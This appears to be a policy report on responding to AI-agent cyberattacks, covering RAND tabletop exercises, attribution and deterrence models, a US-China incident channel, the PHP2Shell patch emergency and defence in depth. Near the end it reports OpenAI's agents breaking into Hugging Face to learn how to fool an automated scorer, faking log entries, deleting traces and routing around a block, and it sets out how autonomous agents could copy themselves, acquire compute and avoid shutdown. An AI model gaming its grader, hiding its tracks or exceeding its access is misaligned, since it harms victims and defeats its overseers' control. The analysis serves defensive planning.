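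They also looked for "no-regret" options, measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

The players also worried about further attacks. Because they didn't know what might come next, they favoured more aggressive responses, as well as preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive. This is worrying because a government that doesn't know what is coming next may not know who attacked it either. It would then be using more force with a greater chance of hitting the wrong target.

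In the second turn, players in every run said that international cooperation would be vital, including with China, which had until then been a possible enemy. They wanted to attack the agents but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They feared that other states would take advantage of the crisis and asked for ways to deter them. Because the agents were silent, the players had to guess at their goals and asked for a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue AI.

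Players in two of the runs also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought the threat was serious enough to ask civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others pointed out that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The no-regret measures from the first turn would have been just as useful in the second. Mobilising against China would have made the second turn much harder, because the players would have needed help from a government they had just threatened with war.

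### What they lacked

The players in every run wanted to shut down the machines most at risk and leave the rest running, but they thought the US government had little ability to do this. It would need to know which robots and vehicles were in use and where, and to get cooperation from the companies that made and ran them, some of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into such machines, because an infected machine might ignore a command sent over the network. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. A system that lets the government switch off every self-driving car would also be an attractive target for attackers.

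The players also wanted to capture copies of the agents and study them quickly, hoping to learn who owned them and whether the attack was deliberate. Studying a captured model might help identify its developer, but it is much less likely to show whether anyone intended the attack, because that usually depends on the operator's instructions. AI companies employ most of the people who could do this analysis, so the government would probably have to arrange their help in advance.

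Players also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a channel, set up by both governments before a crisis, for communicating with China about rogue agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as they had in the second turn, so they put most of their hopes in preparation.

### What four runs can show

Fifty people played the four runs. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs. Smith and colleagues worked from notes of the discussions and do not report how many players favoured each option.

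An exercise like this can't show how likely such an attack is or whether any of the proposed responses would work. It is better evidence of which questions experienced people would ask, though the scenario influenced those too. The players discussed a set of possible actions that their fictional staffs gave them, so their recommendations partly reflect what RAND put on the list. They also wanted better attribution, which is unsurprising because they didn't know who had attacked them.

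Agreement across all four runs still carries some weight, but an idea that came up in only one may be just as important. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and internet networks that everyone needed to coordinate the response. Because the other three groups missed such a serious problem, a fifth group would probably find more.

The exercise was also easier than a real crisis in two ways. Its players considered a rogue AI agent as a suspect from the start, whereas Hugging Face, in its first public account of the intrusion into its systems, assumed that people were behind the attack. In the second turn, the players also learned for certain that nobody controlled the agents. Investigators of a real attack might never be so sure, especially if the agents ran on an open-weight model.

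RAND plans to run the scenario again, perhaps letting players attribute the attack quickly. It might learn more from a version in which the second turn leaves them only 60% sure who attacked.

### Exercises in Europe and in Congress

RAND's European branch has run exercises in which the players did know what kind of attacker they faced. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions appeared, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer could no longer stop the attacks.

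The officials knew that the attackers were criminals but still did not decide quickly. They debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They could not assess the model independently, so they had to rely on what its developer told them. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that their government had backed a dangerous product. Faster attribution, which the American players strongly wanted, would therefore remove only one cause of delay. The European officials wanted governments to agree in advance on what would count as a crisis.

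The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise called *Red Kraken* on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Members of two congressional committees played the US government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent.

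The agent first attacked ports on the West Coast and disrupted them for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport sites, it added attacks on the software and services that connect ports with shippers and the government. In the third move it went after the data used to schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that China would gain mainly from delay and uncertainty at the moment when the United States had to mobilise. (An agent trained on past Chinese operations will tend to repeat them, so the choice of targets is not independent evidence of what China would do.)

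The players in Washington knew from the start who their opponent was, but they still had to work out what an attack meant. Three days of trouble at a port might be a signal, preparation for a war or the start of one. The exercise also illustrates the danger of waiting, since a government that waits until it is certain gives a real enemy the delay it wants. But a government that acts too early may start a conflict with a country that did not attack it.

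### How sure to be before acting

Governments have come close to acting against the wrong suspect before. In 1998, the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while the country was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) reports that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

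A simple rule shows how sure a government should be before it acts. Let $p$ be the probability that the suspect is guilty, $B$ the benefit of acting if the suspect is guilty, and $C$ the cost of acting if the suspect is innocent, both compared with doing nothing. On average, acting is worth

$$pB - (1-p)C$$

This is more than zero only if

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a mistaken response would do four times as much harm as a correct one would do good, the government should be more than 80% sure before it responds. If the harm and the good would be equal, it should be more than 50% sure.

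The table applies this rule to the first turn of a crisis like RAND's. The numbers are made up for illustration, and only their relative sizes matter. For the attack that nobody ordered, the "guilty" party is an AI company whose agents may have escaped its control.

| Suspect | Action | Probability of guilt | $B$ | $C$ | Must be surer than | Average value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
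| Rival state | Military retaliation | 50% | 20 | 80 | 80% | −30 |
| Criminals | Seizing their servers | 20% | 10 | 2 | 17% | +0.4 |
| Nobody (an unordered attack) | Making the company stop its agents | 30% | 30 | 10 | 25% | +2 |

The rival state is the most likely culprit, but it is the only suspect the government should not act against. Seizing the criminals' servers is worthwhile even though the criminals probably did not carry out the attack, because a mistake would do little harm.

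The cost of punishing an innocent state, $C$, also depends on who is responsible. Suppose wrongly retaliating costs 50 if criminals carried out the attack but 100 if no one ordered it, because the government would then lose the other state's help in stopping the agents. Given the probabilities in the table, $C$ averages 80. If investigators then rule out the criminals, the probability that the state is guilty rises from 50% to 62.5%. But $C$ also rises, to 100, so the government now has to be more than 83% sure, and retaliation is still a bad idea.

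Containment is different because it mostly doesn't depend on who the attacker is. Suppose isolating a data centre does 15 units of good if the attack is running through it and 5 units of harm if it isn't. The government should then isolate it if there is more than a 25% chance that the attack is running through it, whether the attack comes from a state, criminals or stray agents. Investigators only have to identify a machine, which is usually the easiest part of attribution.

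A government that wrongly disconnects a data centre can also reconnect it the next day, but it can't undo a military strike. Retaliation can often wait for better evidence, while agents that copy themselves from one network to another become harder to stop by the hour. So it can be right to contain an attack at once and decide later whether to punish the attacker.

But containment can cause harm. Shutting down every self-driving vehicle would strand people, and disconnecting a power company's control systems could cause the blackout the government wanted to prevent. The RAND players worried about such effects but had no estimates of them. Those estimates would be worth preparing in advance, because without them nobody can tell whether a shutdown passes the test above.

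### How better detection can weaken deterrence

The rule above assumes that an attack has already happened, but how a government tends to retaliate also affects whether anyone attacks it. Baliga and colleagues study this with a mathematical model in which several potential attackers face one defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence, which may fail to reveal an attack, point to the wrong attacker, or suggest an attack when there was none. It then decides whom to punish, if anyone, using essentially the same threshold rule.

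In Baliga and colleagues' model, attackers affect each other even if they never communicate. If North Korea attacks more often, it becomes the more likely culprit in any attack. Other attackers then face less suspicion and less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues cite Olympic Destroyer as an example, since North Korea's reputation made it a plausible suspect for an attack Russia could carry out. A policy of concentrating on one or two main enemies can therefore encourage others to attack.

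The paper's most surprising result is that a defender can get better at detecting attacks and yet suffer more of them. The paper illustrates this with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers. The table shows how often each kind of attack leaves each kind of evidence.

| Attack | Iran notices nothing | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
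|---|---|---|---|
| By Israel, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By Israel, after Iran improves its detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By Saudi Arabia, throughout | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Israel and Saudi Arabia get the same number of opportunities to attack. The opportunities vary in value, and the risk of retaliation deters the attackers from taking the less valuable ones. At first, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

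When the evidence points to Israel, Israel is responsible 76% of the time, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. Iran also retaliates when the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, because Saudi Arabia is then always the attacker.

Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. If both countries kept attacking as often as before, only 38% of the attacks that looked Saudi would actually be Saudi, so Iran would stop retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia would then have no reason to hold back and would attack at every opportunity. Some of its attacks would look Israeli, so the share of Israeli-looking attacks that came from Israel would fall from 76% to 62%. Iran would then stop retaliating against Israel too, and Israel would also attack at every opportunity.

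Iran now detects more attacks than before, punishes none of them, and suffers about half as many again.

A very reliable clue can have a similar effect. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses. An attack that contains the code is certainly North Korean, but one without it now seems less likely to be. In a numerical example, Baliga and colleagues assume that investigators find the code in only a quarter of North Korea's attacks. The United States becomes less willing to retaliate when the code is missing, and North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%. A honeypot that sometimes gets a group's agents to reveal their model could cause the same problem if investigators became less willing to attribute an attack to the group when the agents revealed nothing.

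Some improvements always strengthen deterrence in the model, such as reducing false alarms or detecting more attacks whose source is clear. For deterrence alone, missing an attack completely is better than detecting it but being too unsure of its source to punish anyone, because the ambiguous evidence casts doubt on other cases. A real victim would still want to know about the attack, at least to remove the intruder.

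A milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence. Because it has a lower $C$, a government that is unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one. That may be the better choice once an attack has happened, but attackers who expect it have less to fear. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), the same three researchers recommend retaliating aggressively when the source of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. This policy is hard to keep to after an attack that has killed people, when voters want a response and the evidence is poor.

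These results depend on attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's detection is and weighing the risks sensibly. A government that improved its detection in secret would avoid the problem, but it would also lose some of the benefit, since a capability can't deter attackers who don't know about it.

### Deterring an attack that nobody chose

Deterrence works by changing somebody's decision. If nobody decided to attack, a threat of retaliation had no decision to change, and carrying out the threat punishes people who didn't want the attack either.

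Unordered attacks could still weaken deterrence against everyone else. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, such attacks would work much like false alarms, except that the damage is real. Suppose ten attacks a year look like the work of a certain state, which is responsible for nine of them. A government that needs to be 80% sure can retaliate each time. If stray agents add five more attacks that look the same, the state is responsible for only nine of 15, or 60%, and the government should no longer retaliate on that evidence alone. The state can then attack more freely, and if investigators trace an attack to its agents, it can claim that they strayed from some other task.

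Threats might influence the agents themselves, but not necessarily as intended. OpenAI's agents expected an automated scorer to fail them for cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. The expected penalty changed how they cheated and made the consequences worse.

Deterrence is probably more useful when aimed at a person's earlier decision about whether to launch an agent and with what safeguards. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to monitor its tests properly. International law appears to make states answer for their armies' stray agents, and a state that expects this has a reason to limit what those agents can reach. The threat can make companies and states more careful even if they never wanted an attack.

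If a state expects the same retaliation for an accident as for a deliberate attack, it has little reason to admit to the accident and warn the victim. A lighter response to accidents that a state reports promptly would encourage warnings, but it would also reward a state that attacked deliberately and then falsely reported an accident. One way to limit this is to offer the lighter response only if the state hands over the agents' instructions and logs and helps stop the attack.

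### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A state that wants to admit to an accident needs a way to tell the other side, and the Robot Insurgency players asked for a back channel to China for this sort of crisis. During President Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up something similar. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks planned for that month as the first official ones devoted entirely to AI since President Trump returned to office.

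The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. China's announcement used nearly the same words but referred to "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident, names the officials who would answer a call or sets a deadline for reporting. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. They might well need both channels to respond to a serious AI attack.

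In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the wider dialogue on AI aimed to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

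The channel's usefulness will depend on what the two governments are willing to send through it. A denial is very weak evidence of innocence. Suppose the United States thinks China is 50% likely to be behind an attack, certain to deny it if innocent, and 95% likely to deny it if guilty. By Bayes' rule, a denial lowers the probability of guilt only to 49%.

Records would be much better evidence. Suppose an innocent China could produce convincing logs of a stray agent 40% of the time, and a guilty one could forge them only 5% of the time. If China produced such logs, the probability that it had ordered the attack would fall from 50% to 11%. A warning from China before the victim had noticed anything would also be evidence that China had not meant to attack, because it would give the victim a chance to stop the attack.

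But logs can reveal a lot about a country's best models and how it tests them, which neither government wants to disclose. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders still had major disagreements over AI chips and export controls when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China and the United States might also each suspect that the other's request for logs was really an attempt to learn about its models.

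The governments also need people who can use the information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if neither side has agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process". Regular practice might help. For example, officials from both sides could run through the Robot Insurgency scenario together to learn, before a crisis, what each side would ask for and what the other would refuse to send.

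Even an honest government can share only what it knows, so it depends on its AI companies to notice and report incidents. Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, and Beijing had asked Washington about it on 14 July, the day after the intrusion ended. OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done, so American officials would probably have said, truthfully, that they knew of no American involvement.

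## Defending before any attacker is known: the PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, organisations around the world had a few hours to choose the kind of "no-regret" measures that the players in RAND's exercise had looked for. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, had released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers together called PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let a stranger run code on a website's server without logging in. Nobody knew who might attack, or whether anyone outside a few security companies was able to.

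### How word got out

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. If a request hit the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted the server's memory. The other flaw was similar in that PHP could go on using memory from an earlier request after a fatal error at the wrong point. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, every proposed repair had serious drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on which drawbacks to accept.

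AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz found more ways to exploit it within two weeks. These discoveries were a warning that an attacker with similar AI models might have found the flaw too.

The Foundation planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, after giving them privately to large hosting companies and software distributors. This period of secrecy, known as an embargo, failed on the afternoon of 20 October, when the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack, and that copies spread after the company deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day.

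Even so, the software distributor Chainguard published packages containing the fix before the official release. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. The early release protected Chainguard's customers sooner, but it let attackers study the fix before other users had it.

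Some evidence supported Lorenc's side. Amazon announced late on 21 October that somebody had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its honeypots on 17 October, four days before the fixes. Amazon did not know who it was, how they had learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real website.

### The race to patch, and who closed their sites

The published fix was dangerous because attackers could work backwards from it to find the flaws, as exploit_agent did with other patches. Costin Raiu, of the security firm TLP:Black, predicted the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet", according to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

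Many server owners had no fix to install because PHP's developers support only recent versions. The monitoring company Censys found that about 1.5 million of the 2.6 million servers that reported their PHP version were running one that had no fix. Cybersecurity agencies told PHP users to update at once or take their sites offline until they could.

Hundreds of websites went offline that day. The Dutch government suspended its main public portal and DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to official services, and Finland suspended all of its government's public-facing online services (林 (2026), in *PHP脆弱性、海外では“政府サイトごと停止”も オランダの電子認証やWikipedia関連サービスなどにも影響*). The UK ordered dozens of official sites offline to protect the data they held, and the BBC and several local authorities also took precautions (McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The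 Internet Archive closed briefly, and the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own website.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took several systems down for emergency maintenance, which it finished about ten and a half hours after the fixes came out. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) mentions 3,195 outage reports from users at one point that day, though the foundation did not connect them with the maintenance.

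The emergency also disrupted organisations that stayed online. Their staff spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The PHP developer who published the fixes told PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) that he did so at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep.

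### What the attackers managed

By the morning of 26 October, honeypots run by the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, and the rate was still rising (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). But the exploits in circulation mostly did not work.

The confirmed successes were on honeypots belonging to Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, where attackers gained control 35 times. Karimi had made his server unusually easy to exploit by having a single process handle every request, so his results proved that the attack was possible but not that it would work on an ordinary website.

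On 23 October, Unit 42 appeared to have found a real victim when it linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in. People were expecting PHP2Shell attacks that week, which made it easy to attribute any break-in to PHP2Shell.

Honeypots can also mislead in the other direction. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes decoys that recorded a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes. These decoys only imitated PHP servers, so they could not be broken into. Counting attempts on them shows how many people are trying, but not how many would succeed.

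Working exploits did exist. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, said his company had one that worked against standard configurations under normal load and gave complete control of the server. Trail of Bits did not release it.

The October fixes were also incomplete. Researchers disclosed a related flaw two days after the emergency release, and PHP did not fix it until 19 November (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That update repaired seven critical flaws, including one left by the original PHP2Shell fix (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, describes another flaw, reported four days after that update, that reopened the same route. A council that had closed its site until it could install the October fix therefore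 reopened it with a related flaw still unpatched.

### Were the precautions excessive?

On 30 October, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the precautions had largely averted a wave of mass hacking, and credited both the advance distribution of the fixes and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. By contrast, a 4 November headline above Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described an exploit that "ravages servers". On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", an unlikely question if attackers had taken over a large part of the web by then.

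The quiet week is weak evidence that closing websites worked. If closures had been the main protection, attackers should have broken into many of the vulnerable sites that stayed open. Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a fix, yet no wave of break-ins at such sites was known by the end of October. More likely, hardly any attackers had a reliable exploit, and most of the sites that closed would probably have been safe that day even if they had stayed open.

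The advance distribution probably did more good than the closures. It protected large hosting companies before most attackers had heard of the flaws, and the secrecy gave attackers less time to prepare. But this is hard to test because nobody can observe the same month without an embargo. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, particularly if the intruders were spies who wanted to keep their access.

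A precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose closing a council's website for a day costs £5,000 in staff time and inconvenience, and a break-in would cost £500,000. Closing the site is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than one percentage point. On the afternoon of 21 October, a cautious official might have put the chance of mass attacks starting that day at 10%, and the chance that they would hit any given unpatched site at 20%. Together these give a 2% chance of a break-in, so the council should close the site. The official doesn't need to know whether the attackers are Russian spies, teenagers or stray agents.

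The same calculation gives different results for different sites. A site with no private data, which its owner could restore from a backup in an hour, had little reason to close. For DigiD, the potential harm was very large either way, because a break-in could have exposed a whole country's logins and closing DigiD blocked access to many other services. By 26 October, with no working exploit in public, the estimate of 2% would have been much too high. The advice to patch still held, because somebody could reproduce Trail of Bits' exploit at any time.

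Finland's decision to stop every public-facing government service is the hardest to assess. Some of those services may not have used PHP, but checking each one takes time, and a government without an up-to-date list of its software can close services unnecessarily or leave dangerous ones open. Such a list would have made the precautions less disruptive everywhere and would be just as useful in the next emergency.

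### Measures that work against any attacker

Closing a website is a crude last resort. Better defences follow from the "assume breach" approach, and most have to be set up in advance. AI agents change how well each of these defences works, because an agent acts within seconds and keeps going at tedious tasks that a human attacker might abandon.

Fast patching closes the easiest way in before attackers have a working exploit. It doesn't help with a flaw that has no fix yet, and a hurried fix may be incomplete, as happened in October. An update can also break a website or be malicious itself. NotPetya first reached many of its victims through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Large organisations limit these risks by installing an update on a few computers first, but an agent can attack the rest during the testing. For a flaw as serious as PHP2Shell, an hour or two of testing seems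 reasonable, but a month seems too long.

Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access they need. Malwarebytes, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, explains that an attacker who exploits PHP can do what the PHP process is allowed to do. If that process can read the website's pages but not the payroll, breaking into it does not expose the payroll, however fast the attacker is. Least privilege also causes constant small inconveniences. Staff have to request access they used to have, some software stops working until somebody finds the permission it lacks, and busy administrators are tempted to grant full access.

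Separating networks can turn an emergency into ordinary maintenance. PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and management consoles, many of which will never get an update. Sanabria, a security analyst, considered these low-risk as long as untrusted networks could not reach them, and advised fixing public websites first. Separation helps even against an agent that can test thousands of routes through a network in an hour, because it removes routes the agent could otherwise use. Separation is difficult because people need many of those routes for their work. A hospital's scanners, for example, need to send images to doctors' computers, and each exception gives an intruder a possible way through. Separation also fails if the attacker first takes over a computer on the inside.

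Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen password or key is useful. If the Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agents found on the public internet had expired after an hour, most would have stopped working before the agents found them. But an agent that steals a fresh key can use it within seconds, so a short lifetime helps much less against a fast intruder than against one who buys stolen passwords a month later. Tying the key to a particular device helps against both. The main drawback of short-lived credentials is that users depend on the service that issues new ones. If it stops, everyone who relies on it is soon locked out, much as people in the Netherlands were when DigiD went offline.

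Organisations rehearse recovery to prepare for attacks that get through. A tireless attacker will sooner or later find a mistake, and the damage then depends on how quickly the victim can cut off the affected systems, replace the credentials and rebuild from copies that the intruder could not reach. A victim that rebuilds, as Hugging Face did with part of its infrastructure, does not need to understand everything the intruder did, but rebuilding can destroy evidence unless somebody copies the logs first, and it fails if it restores the flaw that let the attacker in. Rehearsals take staff away from other work and sometimes cause outages, and backups need storage and regular testing. For many organisations, 21 October was in effect a fairly low-risk first rehearsal, since they could practise switching off and restoring their websites before anybody had broken in.

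### Why layers must fail independently

Defenders combine these measures because each can fail. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking requests that looked like PHP2Shell attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, about eleven hours before the official fixes were released (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). A website behind that filter had some protection while its owner waited for the update, and had both the filter and the fix once the update was installed.

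How much a second layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose each layer fails to stop 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, two layers let through 10% of 10%, or 1%, and three let through 0.1%. Now suppose that some share of attacks, $c$, defeats every layer at once, perhaps because one stolen administrator's password can switch them all off. The share of attacks that gets through $n$ layers is then

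$$P = c + (1-c)\,q^n$$

where $q$ is how often a layer fails against the other attacks. The table chooses $q$ so that each layer on its own still fails 10% of the time.

| Number of layers | Failures independent | 1% of attacks defeat every layer | 5% of attacks defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.001% |

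In the last column, three layers are about 50 times worse than they would be if they failed independently, and a fourth adds almost no protection. The money would be better spent on fixing the shared weakness, for instance by giving each layer a different administrator.

Cloudflare's filter and the PHP fix were probably less independent than they looked, because both relied on the same understanding of the same flaws. An attack nobody had thought of, such as one using the flaws researchers found in November, might get past both. Limits on what the PHP process could do would have been more independent, because they do not depend on how the attacker got in. But they too would have failed against Trail of Bits' exploit, which took over the whole server. Only a barrier on another machine, such as a separate network for the database, would still have worked.

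Persistence wears down even independent layers. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through, and each is a fresh draw, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once 63% of the time:

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

Few human intruders would make that many attempts, so their boredom once gave defenders extra protection. Defenders now need a system that reacts to failed attempts. If an alarm shuts the attacker out after 50 attempts, the chance of a break-in falls to about 5%. Blocking one address is not enough, because agents can switch to another. Locking the account or isolating the server under attack works better.

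### Attackers who can try again

One objection is that defenders can never stop an attacker they haven't identified. Nobody has publicly identified whoever probed Amazon's honeypot on 17 October. The people behind the 50,000 attempts in Delft's count lost almost nothing by failing, and could use the same computers against the next flaw. Even if defences stop 99% of attacks, an agent that tries 1,000 organisations will still break into about ten, and its operator can run it again the next day. Arresting the operator would protect all 1,000, whereas better defences at one organisation may just send the agent to others.

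That is a good reason for governments to pay for investigations, but not for a council to delay a patch. The council can't arrest anybody. The Olympic Destroyer charges took years, and Russia is unlikely to hand over the officers they named. Punishment also does little to stop agents that nobody sent.

Defence has some deterrent effect because it reduces what an attacker gains from each attempt, but this effect is weaker than it used to be. When a break-in took a skilled person a week, halving the chance of success could make it not worth trying. An agent's failed attempt may cost a few cents, so the operator can make twice as many. Limiting what an intruder can steal after getting in may therefore discourage attackers more than blocking a larger share of their attempts, because retrying does not increase what a successful break-in is worth.

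Containing an attack and tracing it also conflict less than the objection implies, because detailed logs, honeypots and quick isolation help defenders first and investigators later. The two aims conflict mainly in the first hours, when investigators may want to watch an intruder that the defender wants to remove. Watching a slow human intruder for a day might be worth the risk, but the defender should usually copy the logs and cut off an agent that can take control of a network within minutes.

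## Enemy, unknowable opponent, tool or counterparty: four planning assumptions

Patches, separate networks and tested backups help against any attacker. A government that has them still has to decide what else to prepare for, and that depends partly on what it thinks an AI agent is. It could treat agents as enemies, as opponents whose aims nobody can know, as tools whose owners are responsible for them, or as parties that might keep an agreement.

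### Planning for a hostile actor

Dubber and Lazar expect states to build fully autonomous agents for cyber operations, and give two reasons why states would want them. An agent could threaten a country's electricity, water or fuel, which is a powerful way to coerce it. An agent could also serve as a "dead hand" that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government that deployed it or cuts that government's country off from the internet. This would appeal to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Both motives push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

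Their main fear is that a state will lose control of such an agent. A rogue robot tank soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but a rogue software agent could copy itself to machines in many countries, divide its model among them and replace any pieces it lost. Defenders would have to find every piece.

One objection is that agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published formats. WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. In response to the suggestion that states could ban these agents, Dubber and Lazar argue that inspections would be very difficult, because an exploit loses its value once a state reveals it.

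Dubber and Lazar are less convincing on the remaining objection, that defenders would notice a large model moving around. They point out that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anyone noticing in time. But stolen data only needs storage, while a large model also needs expensive chips, and their owner may notice someone using them. Dubber and Lazar suggest that an agent could look for idle chips or neglected cryptocurrency farms, but concede that a model split across distant machines would run slowly.

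A planner who agreed with them would keep such agents away from proxy groups and restrict the publication of the most dangerous research. The planner would also pay for ways to disable an agent that had already escaped, such as feeding it corrupted data or luring parts of it into a honeypot. Water and power companies would keep manual controls and paper records. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026) makes a similar case for technical defences and clear lines of responsibility, and warns that agents could "prove impossible to shut down".

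### A forecast for 2028 to 2030

A March 2026 report estimates that "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" could become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if AI's abilities keep doubling every seven or eight months, though it describes this as a naive extrapolation. The term covers AI systems that can run a whole campaign without supervision, at the level of ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend.

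The report treats these agents as a new weapon and, if their operators lose control of them, as a new kind of attacker. An agent would need all five tactics in the table to survive without an operator. The events of 2026 came close to some of these tactics.

| Tactic | Closest case in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set up and maintain infrastructure | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a stranger's cloud sandbox | The models still ran on OpenAI's computers |
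| Coordinate many copies | About 1,200 of those agents shared a message board and gave each other work | Very little |
| Acquire computing power and money | The agents used other people's accounts, and a suspected criminal built agents inside a victim's cloud | No known agent has paid for its own computing |
| Avoid detection and shutdown | OpenAI's agents faked log entries and tried to delete traces | They were noisy, and OpenAI could stop them |
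| Adapt and improve | They found a new way onto the internet after OpenAI blocked the first | No sign that they improved the underlying model |

The incident in the first row took less skill than its description suggests. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Modal, the company that ran the cloud service, that a customer had left an access point open to anyone on the internet.

Coordination has advanced further than the other tactics. The most important gap is that no agent is known to have moved its own model to machines its operator couldn't reach. Until one does, the operator can end the attack by stopping the model, as OpenAI eventually did.

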